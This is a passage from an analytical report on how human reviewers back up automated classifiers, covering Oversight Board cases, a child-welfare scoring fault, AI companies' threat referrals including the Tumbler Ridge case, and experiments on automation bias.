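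EFF recommends using automation to help moderators, not to replace them. Griffin and Stallman would accept a smaller workforce if its members were better trained and paid and examined representative samples of decisions in detail. If those samples included posts the platform had not acted on, they would also provide the count of missed violations that the Act's reports lack.

### A speech that software flagged 45 times

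Individual cases show in more detail how a flagged post reaches a final decision. On May 16, 2023, a small news outlet in Pakistan posted a ten-minute Facebook video of a politician speaking in parliament. He described a supposed Egyptian custom of sacrificing people to stop the Nile from flooding, and repeated his view that Pakistan would not heal until it hanged its officials, including him.

The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, later took up the case. According to the Board's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024), Meta's software flagged the video 45 times between June and September 2023, and each flag created a report for review. Ordinary reviewers read only two of these reports. The first reviewer found no violation, but the second found that the video broke the rule against inciting violence.

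The outlet was in cross-check, a program that gives certain accounts an extra level of review, so the video stayed up in the meantime. Meta's policy and subject experts decided that it broke no rule, and the Board agreed. Meta might well have removed the video after the second review if the account had been outside the program.

The 45 flags all concerned one video, and similar software was probably reacting to the same words each time, so together they add little to what a reviewer could have learned from one. The experts added something different by considering the whole speech, the outlet's caption and its record of not posting material that incites violence. Meta told the Board that reviewers working at scale can find it difficult to separate real threats from rhetoric, and that its expert teams look at context in more detail.

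The right decision was open to dispute. Khan (2024), in *Public Comment on Oversight Board Case 2023-038-FB-MR (Pakistani Parliament Speech)*, argued on behalf of the Digital Rights Foundation, a Pakistani group, that Meta should have taken the video down. If the Board is right, the software raised a false alarm that one reviewer rejected and another confirmed. If Khan is right, the first reviewer and the experts dismissed a correct flag. Calculating a miss rate from cases like this would first require deciding whose judgment to treat as correct.

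The decision also doesn't specify what the second reviewer saw on the screen, so the flag may or may not have influenced the verdict. Meta may not know in such cases. In an earlier case, two reviewers wrongly removed a post that reported on the Taliban, and Meta told the Oversight Board that it couldn't explain why. Its moderators did not have to record their reasons beyond classifying the content, so nobody could tell from the record whether both reviewers had misunderstood the rules or a flag had influenced them.

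### A cartoon in the wrong database

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon version of the national police crest that showed officers beating a person on the ground. Meta automatically removed the post sixteen months later, after it had received three views and no user reports.

Meta keeps databases of images that human reviewers have judged, converts each image to a string of data called a hash, and searches its platforms for copies. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) explains that a reviewer had mistakenly added the cartoon to a database for criminal organizations. To prevent such mistakes, Meta required two reviewers to agree before an image was added. The decision doesn't explain how the cartoon got past this check.

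The software then repeated the mistake wherever it found the cartoon. Users appealed 215 of the removals, and reviewers reversed 210, or almost 98 percent. This is the strongest evidence in these cases that people can overrule a machine. But each reversal restored only one copy, while the image stayed in the database and kept triggering removals. The successful appeals set off an alert to Meta's engineers, yet the image was still in the database a month later, when the Board raised the case.

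Meta rejected the appeal from the user whose case reached the Board, but changed its reason for the removal from its rule on dangerous organizations to its rule on violence and incitement. It later conceded that both decisions were wrong. The reviewer may have looked for a reason to support the software's decision, or may have misread the cartoon. Meta's databases can also give reviewers guidance about the images they contain, which would be an obvious way to prime reviewers, but the Board doesn't say whether that happened here.

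For a safety argument, wrongly clearing a harmful image would be a more serious error than wrongly removing a harmless one. Meta can also enter an image as harmless, and its software may then ignore every copy, so one reviewer's mistake could let all the copies through. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* describes early tests of a tool that uses appeals to find the causes of false positives. Such a tool could have caught the error with the cartoon, but it would not catch a wrongly cleared image, because nobody would appeal that decision.

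The 215 appeals don't show the database's error rate either. Meta barred the Board from publishing the total number of removals, and the Board found that Meta did not measure the databases' accuracy for each policy.

### A photograph taken for a doctor

In August 2022, The New York Times reported a case in which nobody at Google corrected a mistake made by its software. In February 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. His phone copied the photos to Google's servers, where software flagged them as possible child sexual abuse material. The photos were new, so the software had to judge their content instead of matching them to a known image.

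A human reviewer confirmed the flag. Google closed the father's account and reported him to the authorities. He appealed and explained the medical reason, but Google refused to restore the account. The police investigated and found that he had committed no crime, but Google still stood by its decision.

The reviewer and the software had judged the same pictures, but the explanation for them was in the nurse's request and the doctor's diagnosis. Google said its reviewers had not seen a rash or redness in the photos. It also said a later search of the account had found a video it considered problematic, so its refusal did not rest on the medical photos alone. The police had more evidence and reached a different conclusion.

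The case shows that human review can confirm a false alarm and that an appeal can fail to correct it. It can't show that the flag swayed the reviewer, because someone who saw the same photos without a flag might have judged them the same way. It also can't show how often this happens, because when a reviewer recognizes a medical photo and dismisses the flag, the family never learns of it and no newspaper reports it.

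### Child-welfare staff who saw the wrong score

A software fault in Pennsylvania produced better evidence, because researchers could compare the risk scores staff saw with the scores they should have seen. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, where staff decide which calls to investigate. From August 2016, a tool gave most cases a risk score from 1 to 20, based on the family's administrative records. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home was 18 or higher, the tool marked the case for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

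For a time, the tool wrongly read some of those records as zeros, so staff saw scores that were too low or too high. Most of the errors were small. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with the decisions staff had made in their normal work. The full study covered 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction.

| What staff saw | Share they investigated |
|---|---|
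| Score of 11 to 15, correct or too high | About 30% |
| Score of 11 to 15, too low | Almost 60% |
| Mandatory investigation, all cases | 66% |
| Mandatory investigation, shown by mistake | 57% |

Staff saw the same range of scores in the first two rows, yet they investigated about twice as often when the score understated the risk, so they must have been using other information. They were less consistent in correcting scores that were too high, and did so clearly only at the top of the scale.

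Staff also did well on the most serious understatements. After the tool arrived, they investigated 71 percent of the cases where a correct score would have made investigation mandatory, and this rate was about the same however low the displayed score was. If the other 29 percent or so count as misses, the staff had a credit of about 3.4. The radiologists who used prompts in the 2004 mammography experiment had a credit of only 1.3 for unmarked cancers. The comparison is rough, because a corrected score is still only a prediction and staff may have had good reasons to close a high-scoring case.

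Later investigations support the staff's judgment. Among the investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, more than half of those whose scores were understated later received services, compared with 15 percent of the others. Nobody visited the families whose cases staff closed, so the study can't show how many at-risk children the staff overlooked.

The staff had several advantages over the reviewers in the moderation cases. They heard what the caller said, which the tool did not use. They could also open the county's records, which still had the correct values for the information the tool had read as zero. In Preckshot's terms, they had signal diversity, and their display did not depend on the part that had failed. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed.

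Calls also reached the staff whatever their score, so the study tests whether a wrong score sways people but doesn't measure the harm a classifier does by keeping cases from them. The tool's errors came from a technical fault, not from well-hidden abuse. A misuse reviewer with the full account history might do equally well if a classifier failed because it had lost part of a conversation. A carefully disguised threat is a harder test, since the reviewer may find nothing in the history that reveals it.

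Because their study was retrospective, De-Arteaga and colleagues can't say which of these advantages mattered most. They suggest that showing only the score may have helped. If the tool had also displayed the figures behind it, staff might have spotted the zeros, or they might have trusted the summary and never opened the original records. They also question whether staff hired after the tool was introduced, who had never decided a case without a score, would have caught as many of its mistakes.

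## What AI companies' records show

Chatbot companies describe on their policy pages how they review misuse, and they publish some totals. Police reports, lawsuits and a letter to the Canadian government add details about individual cases, most of them involving users who wrote about violence.

### How a conversation reaches a person

OpenAI looks for misuse with classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching. In its April 2026 post on community safety, OpenAI writes that trained staff assess what the software flags. They can dismiss a case, lower its priority, escalate it or find a violation. On a policy page updated a week later, OpenAI writes only that staff "may review flagged content". Both statements could be true if software closes some flags by itself, but outsiders can't tell how many flags a person reads. OpenAI doesn't mention reading a random sample of unflagged conversations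 in either document.

In 2025 a "small team" reviewed the conversations of users who seemed to be planning to harm others, according to a company statement that Al-Sibai quoted in the online magazine Futurism. The team's members could ban accounts themselves.

*‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Florida arrest report in which investigators wrote that Anthropic monitors Claude for key phrases and potentially threatening content, and that a human review team received one user's statements because they were so severe. This is a police paraphrase, so the real system may be more sophisticated than a search for phrases.

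Anthropic also follows some people over time. It told The Wall Street Journal in July 2026 that it tracks concerning behavior through a "person-of-interest process", according to The American Prospect. The Journal reported that Anthropic's security staff were already tracking several of the people involved in incidents the company reported to the police. Knowing someone's history could help a reviewer, but it could also bias the reviewer toward taking a joke seriously.

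Anthropic has a tool that finds patterns in ordinary traffic without anyone reading the conversations. *Clio* (2024) describes how the tool groups millions of chats by what people use Claude for, such as debugging code or drafting emails. A tool like this might reveal a new kind of misuse that the classifiers miss if many people engage in it, but one person planning one attack is unlikely to show up as a group.

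Anthropic can also use conversations flagged for safety review to improve its detection, even if the user has opted out of training, according to a privacy policy clause reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. The exception covers material that users report too. But if a new classifier is trained mainly on conversations that the previous one flagged, its training data will include few examples of the misuse that the previous one missed.

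Microsoft does no human review for Azure customers it has approved for "modified abuse monitoring", whatever the classifier finds. A safety argument that covers those customers cannot count Microsoft's reviewers as reducing the risk.

### Bans, reports and referrals

The ban totals below come from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and its January and July 2026 updates. The child-safety total comes from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, and OpenAI announced the number of referrals on October 30, 2026.

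| Action | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned by Anthropic | January to June 2025 | 690,000 |
| Accounts banned by Anthropic | July to December 2025 | 1.45 million |
| Accounts banned by Anthropic | January to June 2026 | 11.4 million |
| Child-safety reports by OpenAI | January to June 2026 | 126,597 |
| Referrals to law enforcement by OpenAI | July to September 2026 | More than 200 |

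In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned about 63,000 accounts a day. Reviewing each account for two minutes would have taken more than 260 people working eight hours a day, seven days a week, so software probably made most of these decisions. Many of the bans may not have involved dangerous conversations, because Anthropic also bans accounts for breaches such as using Claude from an unsupported region.

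OpenAI makes roughly 300 times as many child-safety reports in a quarter as referrals to law enforcement. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), its staff report every instance of child sexual abuse material, including requests for it, to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States. A reviewer only has to recognize the material to report it, but has to predict what a person will do before contacting the police about violence. The difference between the totals reflects these different rules as well as how common the two kinds of harm are.

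OpenAI's referrals to the police between July and September 2026 work out at a little over two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI didn't say which countries or agencies received them, how many concerned threats to specific people, how many led to arrests, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) adds that the company didn't say how many accounts it banned or define the warning signs it looks for.

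Judging the reviewers would also require knowing how many cases they read and decided not to refer. The 200 cases they referred could be most of the violent threats they saw or a tiny fraction. If the number doubles next quarter, the cause might be more violence, better detection, looser criteria or more users.

OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to two news stories. One was about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. According to Rijo, the authorities held the farmer for 54 days and released him on August 13. His detention therefore began around June 20, so the referral came before the quarter that OpenAI was counting. His lawyer says he is not guilty and argues that investigators received only what he typed, without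 ChatGPT's replies.

OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and to update it every six months. It has promised anonymized examples, "relevant data" and findings on how effective its safeguards are, but hasn't committed to specific measures. A count of referrals by country would help with public accountability, but a count of cases that reviewers closed and that later proved dangerous would be more useful in a safety argument.

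Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when the user fixates on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. Ending the chat could prevent harmful replies that a human reviewer would see too late, but it could also leave the reviewer with less to read if the user has not yet mentioned a target or a date.

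### Threats that Anthropic reported to the police

Anthropic has reported threats against its staff to the San Francisco police at least nine times in 2026, and five of those threats came from conversations with Claude or the company's customer support service. Focal News' *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) summarizes the police records, which the San Francisco Standard obtained. The table shows three of these cases and the Florida one. Some of the timing comes from Brinsa's *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026).

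| Threat | When Anthropic told the police | What its employee told the police | What happened to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| June: a man in Oklahoma would come to the office with a pistol | In June | The threat was credible | He says he still uses Claude |
| July 29: a user would bomb the headquarters that afternoon | The next day | The threat was not credible | Unclear whether the police arrested anyone |
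| August, a Friday afternoon: a user had bought a rifle and had the CEO "in his sights" | The following Tuesday at 9 a.m. | He was not worried for his own safety | Banned, but not arrested or charged by September 4 |
| September 26: a woman would "shoot up" a sheriff's office in Florida | By September 30 | Not public | Arrested and charged with a felony |

A company spokesperson said of the August case that the safeguards process was "working as intended", but if the threat had been real, the police would have had no warning for more than three days. In the July case, the report came after the time the user had given for the bombing. Anthropic's offices were closed that week, and the analyst doubted the threat partly because no attack had occurred, which he could know only once that time had passed. The records don't show how much of either delay came from waiting in a queue and how much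 from discussion. The nuclear rule of comparing the time available with the time required would apply directly to a threat with a stated time, and the comparison would have to account for weekends.

The employees who spoke to the police in July and August did not treat the flags as proof of danger, yet Anthropic reported both users. The number of referrals therefore doesn't measure how many threats the reviewers believed. Most of these threats concerned Anthropic's own staff, and the company might be quicker to report those than threats against strangers.

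In the Oklahoma case, the employee did a background check and found a criminal history involving violence, which no classifier could have found in the messages. Police can learn more by visiting a home or looking for weapons. Police in South Korea found no dangerous materials after Anthropic gave the FBI a user's messages and data, according to Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police*. In the August case, however, Anthropic refused to show San Francisco officers the messages, The American Prospect reports. Officers who can't see the messages have to rely on the company's reading of them and can't easily correct it.

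All four threats were explicit. Software that looks for key phrases could have found them, so they provide little evidence on whether people catch veiled threats that a classifier misses. Brinsa also notes that Anthropic doesn't explain in its policies what happens to conversations that fall short of a referral. A reviewer's misses would be hidden among those conversations.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

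On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to the authorities. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports that the victims were Van Rootselaar's mother and 11-year-old half-brother, and five students and a teacher at a school. Around two dozen people were injured. OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

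In a February 26 letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote that an automated system had detected the shooter's account in June 2025 (O'Leary, 2026). People then reviewed it to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. According to the letter, OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". After the police named the shooter, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account and reported it to them.

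The Wall Street Journal reported that Van Rootselaar had described scenarios of gun violence over several days, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed the messages, and some urged senior management to contact the Canadian police, but management decided against it.

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in April. On September 2, people who were at the school during the shooting filed 30 more complaints in federal court in San Francisco. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police, but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled them. In one complaint, they say "on information and belief" that Chris Lehane, who leads the team, or someone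 under him made the decision and Altman ratified it. That phrase means the plaintiffs believe the claim but don't have direct knowledge of it.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called the claim about Lehane "absolutely false" and said that political and public relations factors played no part. He said the investigators and the legal department report to him. His denial leaves open whether some investigators recommended a referral.

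Altman apologized to the community for not alerting the police when OpenAI first flagged the account, but his apology doesn't establish who decided against alerting them.

| Stage | What OpenAI acknowledges | What others report or allege |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Software flagged the account in June 2025 | Plaintiffs say the flag was for "gun violence activity and planning" |
| Reading | People reviewed the account, and OpenAI banned it | About a dozen employees discussed the messages, according to the Journal |
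| Threshold | The case did not meet the criteria then, but would now | Plaintiffs say investigators found a credible threat |
| Managers' decision | OpenAI did not tell the police | The Journal says management declined; plaintiffs say the global affairs team overruled investigators, which OpenAI denies |
| Re-entry | OpenAI failed to notice a second account | Plaintiffs make no claim in Bond's account that OpenAI knew of it |

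### Where the protection failed

Detection worked for the first account, and there was plenty of time to act. Human review seems to have worked at least in part, since reviewers saw enough to ban the user and, if the Journal is right, some employees also saw a danger outside ChatGPT.

OpenAI's staff had only part of the evidence. Van Rootselaar had allegedly simulated a mass shooting in a shopping mall on Roblox, which they had no obvious way of seeing. The police might have connected the simulation with what OpenAI had seen. A referral is therefore valuable even if the reviewer is unsure, partly because it brings in people with different information.

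OpenAI attributes the failure to its threshold for referring accounts. O'Leary wrote that the company had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user might not discuss the "target, means, and timing" of an attack. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the June 2025 account. This suggests that the old rule mattered more than any failure to understand the messages, but this judgment is made with hindsight. A fairer test would mix the old file with similar ones that led to no violence and give them all to reviewers who didn't know the outcomes.

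The published wording barely changed. OpenAI told the Journal that a referral in 2025 required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", and its April 2026 policy still requires an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Most of the change is in what evidence is enough to meet that standard. The word "imminent" also fits this case poorly. The attack was eight months away, so reviewers could have been right in June that nothing was imminent and still have left a future attacker unreported.

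An invented example shows how much such a rule can matter. Suppose 100 users are planning attacks. Software flags 80, and reviewers recognize the danger in 64 of those. If the rule requires a target, a means and a date, and only half of the 64 mention all three, the company refers 32 to the police. Flawless reviewers would raise that to 40 if half of the 80 flagged users mentioned all three. Dropping the requirement would raise it to 64 with the original reviewers, but would also send the police to more people who had no intention of hurting anyone.

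The human safeguard includes the managers' decision, because a channel includes everyone whose approval the action needs. Suppose reviewers recognize 80 percent of the known threats in a company's test, but managers approve only half of the reviewers' referrals. The channel's sensitivity is then 40 percent, whether the managers have bad motives or apply a careful standard. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining these safety systems are those who profit from them. He wants regulation with independent authority over AI companies.

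The ban also failed to keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT. OpenAI had a system for finding banned users who return, but it did not find her second account. Without a link to the first account, a reviewer had no reason to open the second, so any sign of growing danger there could have gone unread. Bond reports that Van Rootselaar continued to talk to ChatGPT on the second account, but the public record doesn't show whether those conversations were violent or whether OpenAI's violence classifier missed a threat in them.

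OpenAI may have had one more chance to act. O'Leary wrote that experts had begun helping OpenAI refine its referral criteria "several months" before her letter, which would be before the attack. She didn't mention whether OpenAI rechecked accounts it had banned under the older criteria. Rechecking old decisions after the criteria change could find cases like this one even if the classifier and reviewers don't improve.

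### Automation bias or a limiting rule

Automation bias is a poor explanation for why OpenAI did not refer the case to the police. Employees who followed the software too readily would have leaned towards a referral, especially if their screens showed the label that the plaintiffs describe. OpenAI treated the flag as grounds for a ban but not for a referral. If the Journal's report is accurate, the software flagged a violation of the usage policy, and some employees went further and saw a possible attack on real people. The company's criteria or its managers then prevented that judgment from leading to a referral.

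The software may still have primed reviewers by showing a score or priority that made the case look less urgent, but no public document describes the review screen. The flag may also have influenced the ban. The second account was not selected for review because nobody at OpenAI knew there was anything to read.

Hiding the classifier's output from reviewers would therefore probably not have changed the outcome in June 2025. More careful reading might not have changed it either, if the reviewers already saw the danger. A company could eliminate automation bias and still have a weak safeguard against attacks.

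### What one case can't measure

The Tumbler Ridge case isn't enough to calculate an error rate, because OpenAI has not published how many similar accounts it declined to refer to the police in 2025. The share belonging to a future killer would be one in 50 if it declined to refer 50 accounts, and one in 50,000 if it declined to refer 50,000. In the second case, referring every account would also have meant reporting 49,999 other people to the police.

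Even with that number, one attack would give only a rough estimate of the rate, because a single event in a year is statistically compatible with a long-run average of about 0.03 to 5.6 events a year. The true uncertainty is larger, because the public learned of this decision only after the attack. The count would also have to include attacks by users whom no system flagged. Florida's attorney general is investigating OpenAI over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, whose accused gunman allegedly asked ChatGPT for advice. Such a case would help measure the safeguards only if the company disclosed whether its software had flagged the user and whether anyone had read the conversations.

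The first Tumbler Ridge account also can't help to estimate the reviewers' credit as a backup, because the classifier caught it.

A safety case about violence would need separate figures for bans and police referrals, just as blocking a reply and banning an account need separate credits. In June 2025, one human review led to a ban but no call to the police.

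## Tested ways to keep reviewers' judgment independent

Researchers have tested several ways to improve how reviewers read a case. Most reduce priming. A few give reviewers better evidence, which can help with cases that are hard for both people and machines. A different review screen would not have changed OpenAI's rule for calling the police. It also can't help with conversations that reviewers never see, so selection needs a separate remedy.

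### Asking for the human's judgment first

Forensic laboratories guard against priming with linear sequential unmasking, in which the examiner studies the evidence from the crime scene before seeing the suspect's material. *Biased and Biasing* explains that even relevant information can bias an examiner who sees it too early. For example, someone who already knows the suspect's fingerprint may find its features in a smudged print. An expanded version of the procedure, described in *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, orders information by how biasing, objective and relevant it is. Under this ordering, a misuse reviewer would probably read the conversation first, then the account's history, and then the classifier's score.

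*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of recording a diagnosis before seeing an AI's output. In the study, 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start, and the other eight recorded their own diagnosis first. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71 percent of the time and the second group 65 percent.

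The effect on misses was much smaller. Among the findings on which radiologists usually agree, the first group missed 27 percent of those the AI had missed, and the second missed 25 percent. The credits (one divided by the miss rate) are 3.7 and 4.0, a difference well within the margin of error. The AI missed only about 16 of the 91 findings in the whole set, so the trial was unlikely to detect a moderate benefit.

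Deciding before seeing the AI's answer took no measurable extra time. But the radiologists who did so then changed their minds in only 5 percent of the cases where they disagreed with the AI, although it was more accurate than they were. They also rated the AI as less useful.

### Saying only that the machine was unsure

A company can tell reviewers why they are seeing a case without telling them the classifier's prediction. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people whether wildlife camera photos contained an animal. A model had been unsure about these photos, and its guess was right for half of them. With each photo, people saw the model's guess, a note that the model had deferred to a human, both, or neither.

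People were right 58.4 percent of the time with neither message and 61.9 percent with the note alone. The researchers think the note made people concentrate harder, though they didn't measure effort. On photos the model had misread, people who saw only its guess were right 42 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent in the other conditions.

Hiding the guess therefore removed a harmful influence, but people still got only 51 percent right on photos the model had misread, which is about chance. Without seeing the guess, the same people got 66 percent right on photos the model had read correctly. Most of the remaining problem was that the same photos were hard for both people and the model. Content moderation may have this problem too. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reports the pattern from a comparison of 1,854 American adults and six AI models that judged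 which of two posts was more likely to break a policy.

A deferral note is an easy remedy to try, but reviewers might soon stop noticing it if every case in their queue carries the same one.

### Forcing people to think

If reviewers must see the machine's answer, the screen can at least make that answer harder to accept without thought. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 online workers photos of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly three quarters of the time. Some workers saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds or give their own answer first.

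| Help with the task | Right ingredient, all meals | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Credit as a check on the AI's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 49% | 2.0 |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 56% | 8% | 1.1 |
| The same, after a click, a wait or a first answer | 57% | 27% | 1.4 |

When the AI was wrong, its suggestions made people perform worse, and forcing them to think recovered less than half of that loss. The three methods did not differ significantly, so answering first gave these workers no clear advantage over simply waiting. The veterinary radiologists were much less likely to change their first answers, perhaps because they knew their subject.

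Workers also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that best protected their independent judgment, so a company that chose its review tool by staff preference could easily pick a less protective one.

### Showing evidence without a verdict

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found a way for an AI to help people when it was right without hurting them when it was wrong. At Google DeepMind, an AI checked facts in 1,918 sentences written by a language model. The researchers accepted its high-confidence verdicts and gave people the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest. Separate groups saw different parts of the AI's work.

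People who saw only the AI's search results and quoted evidence were right on 79 percent of the sentences that the AI had judged correctly, compared with 71 percent for people without help. On the sentences the AI had misjudged, they were right 64 percent of the time, compared with 61.5 percent without help, a difference that could be chance. Also showing people the AI's reasoning and verdict raised their accuracy to about 85 percent when the AI was right, but made them significantly less accurate than people without help when it was wrong.

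In the example of the former supervisor, an equivalent tool would show the reviewer the user's earlier questions about shifts and weapons without a label or score. This can reduce shared difficulty as well as priming, because the reviewer sees evidence that a single message lacks. The selected evidence can still mislead the reviewer if the tool leaves out the threat.

With practice, people's unaided accuracy on the full set rose from 75 to 83 percent. After that, showing them the evidence no longer helped, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were alone. A remedy that works for new reviewers may therefore need retesting after a few months.

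### Accountability, warnings and planted cases

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that people in a simulated flight task showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In a related experiment, Skitka and colleagues trained people to recognise automation bias. The training reduced errors from following a wrong prompt, but not errors from overlooking a problem the software hadn't reported, which matter more when reviewers serve as a backup to a classifier.

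Warnings have a similar weakness. A mild warning that the software's marks could be misleading did not help untrained volunteers who searched mammograms for cancer. When half the images contained a cancer, a blunt instruction to ignore the marks reduced the number of cancers missed because of misplaced marks. When only a tenth did, the instruction reduced false alarms but not misses.

Planted test cases put more pressure on reviewers to search. At airports, software inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags and tells screeners whether they caught them. This keeps targets from becoming so rare that screeners stop expecting them, and it measures misses that nobody would otherwise notice. For misuse review, the most useful cases to plant would be real conversations that the classifier missed, with the classifier's original scores.

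Crime laboratories also use blind tests. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* describes how managers of Houston's firearms section make their own test evidence by firing guns from the laboratory's collection. *A part-declared blind testing program in firearms examination*, by Kerkhoff, Stoel and colleagues, describes how Dutch police, supervised by a university, submitted 21 tests to the national forensic institute as real cases. Using outside organisers, as the Dutch program did, makes it harder for managers to warn their staff or choose easy cases.

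A company that tests its reviewers with planted threats may be tempted to make them too easy. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) reports that firearms examiners usually have error rates of 1 percent or less on a widely used proficiency test, and that the head of the company behind it has acknowledged commercial pressure to make its tests easier. When one test in 2023 included three bullets that were hard to distinguish from those fired by the reference gun, examiners wrongly matched them 19 percent of the time and answered "inconclusive" in about half of the comparisons. A company that planted only blatant threats would learn just as little from a good score. It would also have to decide how to score a reviewer who escalates a case without deciding it, and make sure that no planted threat reached the police.

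### When a second reviewer helps

A second reviewer adds little independence if both see the same automated label. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), five people reviewed AI-generated advertisements alongside findings by AI judges. They accepted 75 percent of the findings about errors in how the product looked, although labels from reviewers who couldn't see the findings supported only 46 percent. One reviewer marked far fewer scenes than a colleague when the findings were hidden, but almost as many as the others when they were visible, so some of the agreement between reviewers came from seeing the same findings. Skitka and colleagues likewise found that two-person crews were no better than individuals at catching what an automated aid had missed.

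The first reviewer's verdict can also influence the second reviewer. In ordinary firearms casework, the second examiner sees the first one's conclusions. According to *Blind testing in firearms*, Houston's laboratory hides them in one case a month. *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison* compares the two procedures on real cases. The odds that the two examiners would disagree about the strength of the evidence were about five times as high when the second worked blind. Some of that extra disagreement may be noise, but Scurich and Albright conclude that second examiners who know the first verdict tend to reinforce errors.

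Working blind still doesn't make two people's errors independent. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, examiners missed 8.8 percent of true matches. If their errors were unrelated, a blind second examiner would repeat about 8.8 percent of the first one's misses, for a credit of 11. The researchers estimate that the second examiner would repeat 19 percent, for a credit of about 5 if every disagreement leads to a correction. When the original examiners saw the same prints again months later, they repeated only 30 percent of their own misses, so a different person was a somewhat better check than the same person on another day.

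### Choosing which cases get more attention

Having two reviewers judge every case blind would double the work, so a company might do this only for contentious cases. Venire, a system for volunteer moderators on Reddit, predicts how each moderator would vote and recommends a panel when they are likely to disagree. Panel members can't see earlier votes until they have cast their own (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, *Venire*, 2024). In a simulation on a large set of toxic comments, sending a third of the cases to panels made decisions about as consistent as sending all of them. On a smaller set, judged under a real subreddit's rule, reaching that consistency required sending 60 percent of the cases to panels.

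Consistent decisions can still be wrong. If every moderator would mistake a coded threat for slang, Venire would probably predict agreement and not recommend a panel. It also works only on cases already in the moderation queue, so it doesn't affect which cases are selected for review.

Sending people the cases where the classifier is unsure can direct them to its mistakes, but only if its confidence falls when it is wrong, as it did in the DeepMind study. The AI was right on 60.5 percent of the 280 sentences it was least sure about, while people were right on 71.3 percent. Using people's verdicts for those sentences raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7 to 89.3 percent.

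Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried the same approach on a wider range of tasks and gained only 0.4 percentage points, which could be chance. On the three tasks that involved detecting deception, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 percent of items, while the AI was wrong on about 31 percent, so even perfect routing would have corrected fewer than a third of the AI's errors, for a credit of 1.4. The people were online workers paired with a small 2025 model, and trained reviewers might do better.

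### Does blind review waste good evidence?

Hiding a good classifier's score can make reviewers less accurate, because the score is evidence. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) supports this. People who checked court cases with an AI's recommendations sometimes followed wrong ones, but they gained more from the correct ones.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) offer a partial answer in *Beyond AI advice*, a reanalysis of more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, including medical images, fake videos and news headlines. In their preferred arrangement, a person and an AI judge each case separately, and if they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's verdict. The AI's answer counts as a vote but doesn't influence either person's judgment. This arrangement was 4.45 percentage points more accurate on average than showing one person the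 AI's advice.

The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy compared with people who judged alone. The figures for advice are derived from the paper's other comparisons.

| Arrangement | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One person sees the AI's advice | +5.5 | −5.3 |
| Separate judgments, second person breaks ties | +15.9 | −17.2 |

Both arrangements improved overall accuracy because the AI was right in 77 percent of cases. Only the last column measures how well people back up the AI, and the team with the higher overall accuracy did worse there. It did worse because, under the voting rule, the AI's verdict stands unless two people reject it. When one person had correctly disagreed with the AI, the second agreed with that person only 47 percent of the time.

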